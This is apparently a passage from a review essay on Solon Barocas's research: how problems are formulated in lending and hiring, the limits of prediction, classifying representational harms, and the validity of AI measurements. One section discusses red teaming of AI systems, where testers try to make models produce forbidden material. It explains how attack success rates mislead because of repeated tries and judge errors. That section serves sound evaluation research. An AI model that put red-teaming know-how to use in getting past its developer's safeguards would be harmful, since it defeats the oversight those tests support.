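Their main case is a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan and sold these "leads" to dealers. Managers wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying. After some argument they agreed that a good lead was a person whom a particular dealer would finance, so the task became matching people to dealers. But few dealers shared their decisions with CarCorp. The company did have rough credit scores for about 10% of its leads, and its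 analysts believed that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of getting a loan. The goal of improving lead quality therefore became predicting who had a credit score above 500.

Even that failed, because the scores came as ranges and one common range, 476 to 525, straddled the cutoff. For people in that range, the models did barely better than random guessing. The team looked for free outside data, found nothing that helped, decided not to pay for more, and halted the project two months later.

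The two versions of the task would have affected borrowers differently. Matching gives nearly everyone a chance with some dealer, but it repeats whatever prejudices the dealers already have. A cutoff might push dealers to consider people they had tended to pass over, but anyone below 500 might never reach a dealer. Passi and Barocas decline to say which is fairer. The team never openly discussed the question, because it chose between the versions based on cost and available data. This was one project at one company, and it affected no borrowers. Still, the researchers saw similar dynamics in several of the company's other projects, and a fairness test on the finished model would have come too late to reopen the choice.

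Barocas's group then looked at how companies use formal criteria. In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019) started from a list of 322 recruiting companies and found 18 that sold algorithmic assessments of job applicants, such as questionnaires, games and video interviews. In April 2019 they read everything on the vendors' websites. Fifteen vendors mentioned bias, but only seven discussed legal compliance or adverse impact (a disparity in selection rates) in their own products, and three of those seven named the four-fifths rule.

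Every vendor that made a concrete claim about fairness meant equal selection rates. Several described the same procedure, in which they build a model, test it for a disparity, remove or give less weight to the features that correlate with the protected trait, and test again. Raghavan and colleagues noted that federal guidelines require an employer to validate a selection method only if it has a disparate impact, so an employer whose model passes the four-fifths rule may never have to show that the model predicts job performance. The model may also rank men accurately and women almost at random without failing the rule.

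Raghavan later told ACM that the rule "has become a target for optimization", referring to the tuning of models to pass it. The vendor study provides only limited support for this because it relied on vendors' websites. The researchers saw no models and could not tell what else the vendors did in private. They also stressed that many of these companies had set out to be fairer than human recruiters.

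### Defending formalization and doubting prediction

Raghavan and colleagues admit that formal definitions have lent credibility to vague claims about "de-biasing", but they defend the definitions as a way to ask focused questions. Their own study is a decent example. Because "unbiased" has several exact meanings, they could show that vendors had settled on one and had little incentive to check the others.

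Barocas, Kleinberg, Raghavan and Karen Levy developed the defense with Rediet Abebe and David Robinson in *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020). Anyone who builds a model has to state its goal and inputs explicitly, which lets other people dispute them. Computing can also measure a social problem, show that a promised technical solution won't work, or draw public attention to an older injustice. For example, the impossibility theorem is a good answer to a vendor who promises fairness in every sense, and the controversy over COMPAS got many people arguing about pretrial detention. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* presents these roles as supporting wider efforts at change. Green cites the paper in support of much the same point, so he and Barocas agree more than his remark about the textbook suggests.

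However, CarCorp is a problem for this defense. Its staff made their goal explicit, down to a number, but nobody debated whether it was fair, and the people looking for loans had no way of knowing the number existed.

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Barocas and Arvind Narayanan go further and ask whether institutions should make such predictions at all. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, and chose eight consequential systems that make decisions about individuals by predicting their futures. They tested each system against seven objections, including that the measured outcome differs from the real goal, that people's futures are hard to predict, and that those affected cannot contest the result. All seven applied to all eight systems, and redesign would not easily remove them. Wang and her colleagues concluded that developers should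 have to justify deploying such a system, rather than critics having to prove it harmful.

This directly answers the complaint that fairness research never considers doing without the model, but it leaves open what to do instead. Decades of experiments have shown that human recruiters discriminate against women and ethnic minorities, so dropping a bad hiring model may return the decision to those recruiters.

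In *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2024), Lydia Liu, Barocas, Kleinberg and Levy examined when an accurate prediction helps someone choose what to do. Suppose two students have the same 70% risk of dropping out, one because she can't pay her fees and the other because he is failing mathematics. An adviser can see from the risk score that both need help, but not which one needs a grant and which one needs a tutor. In the paper's mathematical model, predicting the outcome leads to the best choice of action only when a single action is decisive for everyone. Otherwise the college would do better to measure things it can act on, such as unpaid fees. The result is theoretical, and its importance at a given college depends on what help the college can offer.

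McConvey and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Liu, Barocas and many others that treats a prediction system as a policy intervention, to be judged by its effects on people in a particular setting. On that view, a fairness test should examine more than error rates, since equalizing them among students achieves little if the college has no tutors.

### Who gets to decide

These papers answer the charge that Barocas's work is limited to the model itself. He and his co-authors have studied how companies choose the target, what a prediction is for and whether to predict at all. They have studied less who makes those choices. Wang and her colleagues offer a list of questions for contesting a system, but a vendor can ignore the list unless some official has the power to refuse deployment. In the hiring study, Barocas and his co-authors asked for more openness from vendors and clearer guidance from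 the EEOC, which has since stopped investigating disparate impact.

The critics focus on power. Birhane and colleagues read four years of papers from two leading AI ethics conferences, one of which Barocas helped launch, and judged that most treated harm to marginalized groups only shallowly. They want research that examines who holds power over a system and who is harmed when it fails. Green wants disadvantaged communities to have a significant voice in deciding which inequalities count as unjust. McConvey and colleagues make the most concrete proposals. They suggest student boards with authority over fairness criteria, and contracts that give colleges regular audits and remedies when disparities exceed an agreed limit.

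A college would still have to get a vendor to sign such a contract, and McConvey and her colleagues concede that a single institution has little bargaining power in a concentrated market. Green also acknowledges that his method cannot give reformers the political strength to carry it out. Job applicants have even less bargaining power than colleges because they are not the vendor's customers and have no contract to negotiate.

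## Classifying harms and testing whether measurements of AI are valid

Hiring, lending and bail software informs decisions about people, so a tester can count who gets the job, the loan or the release. Many other AI systems, such as search engines, photo-labeling apps and chatbots, don't make or inform decisions of this kind, so they have no selection rate to check.

In 2017, at a conference in Philadelphia, Barocas, Crawford, Shapiro and Wallach presented a distinction between allocative and representational harms, which helped researchers describe what could still go wrong. A bank that unfairly refuses loans to members of a group causes allocative harm. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023), Katzman, Wang and colleagues, including Barocas and Wallach, give an example of representational harm: a search engine that returned pornographic websites for "Black girls" but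 not for "white girls". Such results can change what people believe about a group, and so its standing in society. They note that most early work on fairness concerned allocation, in areas such as employment, finance and housing, and that image and language systems rarely allocate anything.

Several later papers cite the 2017 paper together with "The Trouble with Bias", a keynote Crawford gave the same year at a leading machine-learning conference. It is therefore impossible to tell from these citations which did more to spread the idea.

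### What researchers meant by "bias"

Barocas and three co-authors soon applied the distinction to their own field in *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett et al., 2020). They collected 146 papers about bias in language software, all available before May 2020. For each paper, they recorded which harm the researchers gave as their reason for the work and which harm their method addressed. A paper could count in more than one category, and the table of results leaves out 20 surveys and frameworks.

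| | Papers giving it as a reason | Papers with a method for it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocative harms | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harms | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations with a group's language | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |

The problem in the first row is the most damaging. Researchers warned that biased software might filter out résumés, but they measured associations between words without checking whether those associations changed who got an interview.

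They also used the same term for different problems. "Racial bias" could mean that a system associated African American names with unpleasant words, or that it rated tweets in African-American English as more offensive than other tweets. The associations affect people mentioned in a text, while the ratings affect the people who write it, so fixing one problem might not help with the other. Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers to state which behavior is harmful, to whom and why, and to treat representational harm as bad in itself, whether or not it later leads to someone losing a job.

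The survey uses Barocas's own categories to sort the papers, so it can't show that those categories are the right ones. But the gap between 30 and 4 would remain under most other ways of dividing up representational harm.

Researchers at other companies also used the categories. At DeepMind, Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, listed them among the things to specify when designing a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. They classified 17 benchmarks and found that none directly measured unfair allocation. They added a third category, capability fairness, for cases such as a model that answers questions about one group less accurately than questions about another. Capability fairness is much easier to test than a real-world outcome, but it relies on an expectation that gaps in performance will lead to harm later.

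### Four harms and five ways to measure them

"Representational harm" is itself a broad label. Katzman and colleagues divided it into four types, using software that attaches descriptive tags to images:

- Reifying a group means treating it as natural and fixed, as when software sorts everyone into two genders by appearance.
- Stereotyping occurs when software tags female doctors as nurses.
- Google Photos demeaned Black people when it tagged a picture of them as gorillas.
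- Software erases a group when, for example, it fails to apply the tag "person" to people wearing hijabs.

They then grouped existing tests into five approaches and found that each could measure all four harms. To look for stereotyping, a tester could search for tags such as "girly", or compare how often men and women receive tags about their professions. The tester could also compare how accurately the software tags male and female doctors, try it on similar photographs of male and female chief executives, or inspect which part of an image led to a tag. These tests may well disagree, and a reader can't tell from one test's score which harm the tester had in mind. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, by Laird, Barocas and colleagues, used several techniques for each of five harms.

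### Measuring stereotyping in a chatbot

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general procedure for measuring abstract qualities of AI systems. Barocas is one of its 20 authors, and much of the procedure predates the paper. The political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published the procedure's four levels in 2001, and Abigail Jacobs and Wallach applied its validity checks to algorithmic fairness in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021).

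Suppose a company wants to know how often its careers chatbot stereotypes women and people over 40. The background concept is everything people mean by "stereotyping". People disagree about whether the word covers flattering generalizations as well as insulting ones, and whether it covers statistically true ones.

The company has to choose an explicit definition, called the systematized concept. It could borrow one from *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025). Under that definition, a sentence, even a flattering one, stereotypes if it presents members of a group as like each other and unlike other people, and treats the shared trait as a mark of truly belonging to the group. The paper lists four patterns: describing a group this way ("women are caring"), caricaturing one person as a typical member, saying what members should be,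 and saying what they shouldn't be. The company decides to count each pattern in each reply and add up the counts.

It builds its measurement instruments only after that. These might be written guidelines, trained annotators and a procedure for adding up their marks. A classifier trained to find the four patterns would be another instrument for the same concept. The last level is the instance-level measurements, such as counts of two stereotyping sentences in one reply and none in the next.

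Wallach and colleagues think AI researchers tend to jump from the background concept to an instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used stereotyping benchmarks, gave crowdworkers only a high-level definition. Each worker had to decide whether a true generalization was a stereotype. If workers decided differently, the final score mixes several concepts. The managers at CarCorp made a similar jump when they treated a credit score above 500 as "a good lead". Writing the definition down first also lets more people argue about it. For example, an older worker can object to a list of patterns more easily than to a classifier.

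The company still has to find out whether its numbers mean what it thinks they mean. The framework has seven checks, applied here to the invented chatbot:

| Check | What the company does | What it could find |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Asks a colleague whether the definition and guidelines look reasonable | Every example in the guidelines concerns women, and none concerns older workers |
| Content validity | Asks women and older workers whether the patterns cover what matters, and audits the counting | The chatbot suggests nursing to women and engineering to men, which fits none of the patterns |
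| Convergent validity | Compares its counts with those of a validated classifier for the same patterns | The classifier finds three times as many, so one of the instruments departs from the definition |
| Discriminant validity | Compares its counts with a measure of hostile text | The two match almost perfectly, so the annotators may be marking rudeness |
| Hypothesis validity | Tests something it already knows, such as that stereotyping draws complaints | Replies with high counts draw no more complaints than the rest |
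| Predictive validity | Uses the counts to predict whether the user's question mentioned women or older people | The counts are no help |
| Consequential validity | Looks at what happens when people act on the results | The company blocks flagged replies, including advice to a woman who asked about sexism at work |

The nursing example shows a limit of the definition. Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that they look for particular behaviors and don't compare how a system treats different groups. A suggestion to consider nursing is harmless in any single reply, and the problem appears only across many replies, which Rauh and colleagues call a distributional harm. If the company reported a low count as "little stereotyping", it would be wrong no matter how careful its annotators were.

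The company may also lack what some of the checks require. Testing convergent validity requires a second, already validated instrument, and testing hypothesis validity requires an established fact about stereotyping in chatbots. Wallach and colleagues do not set a threshold for passing the checks. They ask for more evidence when the stakes are higher, and for new checks whenever someone uses an instrument in a new setting.

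### Comparing the results of security tests

In red teaming, testers try to make an AI system produce material that its developer forbids. They often report an attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests on which they succeeded, and readers use these rates to rank systems by safety. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), which Barocas co-wrote, argues that many such rankings lack support.

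One problem is that the success rate depends on how many tries a tester allows per request. If each try has a 1% chance of success, 300 tries have a 95% chance of at least one success, by the same arithmetic as in the example of retraining a model 300 times. A tester who allows 300 tries will therefore report a far higher rate than one who allows a single try, even on the same system. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison with this kind of mismatch, which they liken to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

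Some requests may also not break the rules they are meant to break. Researchers examined ten requests from one published set that were meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two harmless. Answering a harmless request is not unsafe, but the test counts it as a failure.

Finally, somebody has to judge each response, and judges make mistakes. On average, with one try per request, the reported rate is

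reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, and TPR and FPR are the shares of real successes and of failed attempts that the judge counts as successes. Suppose two systems have the same true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Reported rate | 0.38 + 0.08 = 46% | 0.45 + 0.15 = 60% |

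System B looks considerably less safe, although the two are equally safe. This can happen in practice. Other researchers had noticed that their judges often misclassified a safe behavior of the model Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error they rarely saw with other models. Testers can correct for such differences if they measure the judge's errors separately for each system, but few do.

The argument applies most directly to comparisons of success rates, but Chouldechova and colleagues extend it to other evaluations of AI systems, such as tests for stereotyping. A red team that finds one serious weakness has still learned something useful, even if it never calculates a success rate.

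### When human raters can reasonably disagree

Developers now often use one AI model to judge another's outputs. To validate the judge, they usually ask several people to rate each output, combine the ratings into a single correct label, and count how often the judge agrees with it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues object in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) that some outputs have no single correct label.

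Say ten people rate whether one of the chatbot's replies is stereotyping. Two think only "yes" is reasonable, two think only "no" is, and six think either answer is. If they must choose one answer and those six choose "no", the result is eight to two for "no", and an AI judge that answers "yes" looks wrong. But eight of the ten consider "yes" reasonable, so a company that wants to block anything most people could reasonably call stereotyping should prefer the judge that answers "yes".

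Guerdan and colleagues express the general problem as

O = F(Eθ)

where θ is the share of raters who hold each set of reasonable answers, E represents their careless errors, F represents how they choose when they must pick one answer, and O is what the developer sees. In the example, assuming no errors, θ is 20% "yes" only, 20% "no" only and 60% both. O is 20% "yes" if everyone in the large group picks "no", and 80% "yes" if they all pick "yes". The developer would see opposite results from identical opinions.

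*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* recommends letting raters select every answer they find reasonable. Its final version reports experiments with 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models. Judges selected with the usual method performed up to 31% worse than those selected with the paper's method. That is the worst case, so many developers who keep the usual method would lose less than that.

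### Does the harm happen in the text or in the reader?

All of this work measures what systems produce. Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, argue that this misses the harm itself. They surveyed definitions of representational harm and found that nearly all were based on observable behavior, such as derogatory language or discrimination. In one example, an algorithm labels someone a credit risk but the person still gets the loan. The borrower suffers no allocative harm, but the label may wrongly lead them to think less of themselves.

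Chien and Danks would define representational harm as a change in people's thoughts or feelings that may later hurt them. Psychologists already have questionnaires that measure some of these changes, including stress, social anxiety and regret over decisions. Chien and Danks add that focusing on outputs leaves it unclear whether biased text causes inequality or only reflects it. An association may even be useful. If people with less education really are more likely to struggle with loans, hiding that fact could lead a bank to lend to them without offering the support they need.

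Corvi and colleagues, who work with Barocas at Microsoft, reply that a full account needs both approaches, since theirs classifies what a system does and Chien and Danks's classifies what happens to people afterwards. This division of labor is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the question about causes. Corvi and colleagues hold that a stereotyping sentence reinforces a social hierarchy at the moment the system produces it. That makes the sentence harmful by definition, and a skeptic who asks whether it changed anyone's beliefs will want evidence from people.

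Researchers also disagree about who suffers a representational harm. Katzman and colleagues hold that it affects the standing of a whole group, and they treat denying someone the chance to describe their own identity as a separate, individual harm. On their view, the borrower who loses confidence would not have suffered a representational harm unless the label also affected how people see some group. Chien and Danks include harms to individuals as well as groups.

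Their own proposal is hard to carry out. They concede that surveying users after every conversation would annoy them and bias the answers, so companies would often have to infer changes in thinking from behavior. A company might collect much the same data under either definition, but it would draw different conclusions from them.

### Why practitioners build their own tests

For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), Harvey, Sheng and colleagues interviewed 12 people whose jobs included testing language systems for these harms. All 12 had run into problems that stopped them from using publicly available tests, and no more than two of them used any one test.

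Many participants complained about the validity of the tests. One opened a dataset for measuring gender bias in hate-speech detection and found that the samples often just contained gendered words. Half were uneasy about public benchmarks because a model might have trained on the answers. All had rejected tests that didn't fit their product, and many had written their own. Even when a test worked, they could be unsure what score should concern them. One asked, "when will this number become problematic?"

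Participants also faced obstacles unrelated to the quality of the tests. Some lacked time to search for tests, some couldn't send customers' data to outside tools, and some worked for companies that gave them little reason to measure representational harm. Harvey and colleagues recommend that designers publish their definitions, explain what high and low scores mean, and make tests easy to adapt, but clearer definitions won't give participants more time or make their employers more interested.

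Most of the interviewers are Barocas's colleagues at Microsoft, so the criticism comes from people who already favored measurement theory. The sample is also small and probably skewed toward people with complaints. The team emailed 73 practitioners they didn't know and interviewed one of them. The interviews took place in mid-2024, before the 2025 framework paper, so they don't show whether practitioners would find its procedure easier.

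Wallach and colleagues admit that getting AI researchers to adopt the framework will take a lot of work, but say that any serious improvement would. They also concede that measurement alone doesn't reduce harm. In a shorter version, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024), they write that social scientists have repeatedly seen a better understanding of a problem fail to produce better policy.

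Some of Harvey's participants took this reasoning further and put off measuring any harm they had no plan to fix. That saves time but is risky, because fixing one harm can cause another. Katzman and colleagues describe a photograph of suffragists marching that software tags only as "people", "walking" and "street". Removing all gender tags would stop the software from guessing anyone's gender, but would also guarantee descriptions like this one, which leave out what the march was about. A team that measured only stereotyping would record an improvement and miss the new harm.
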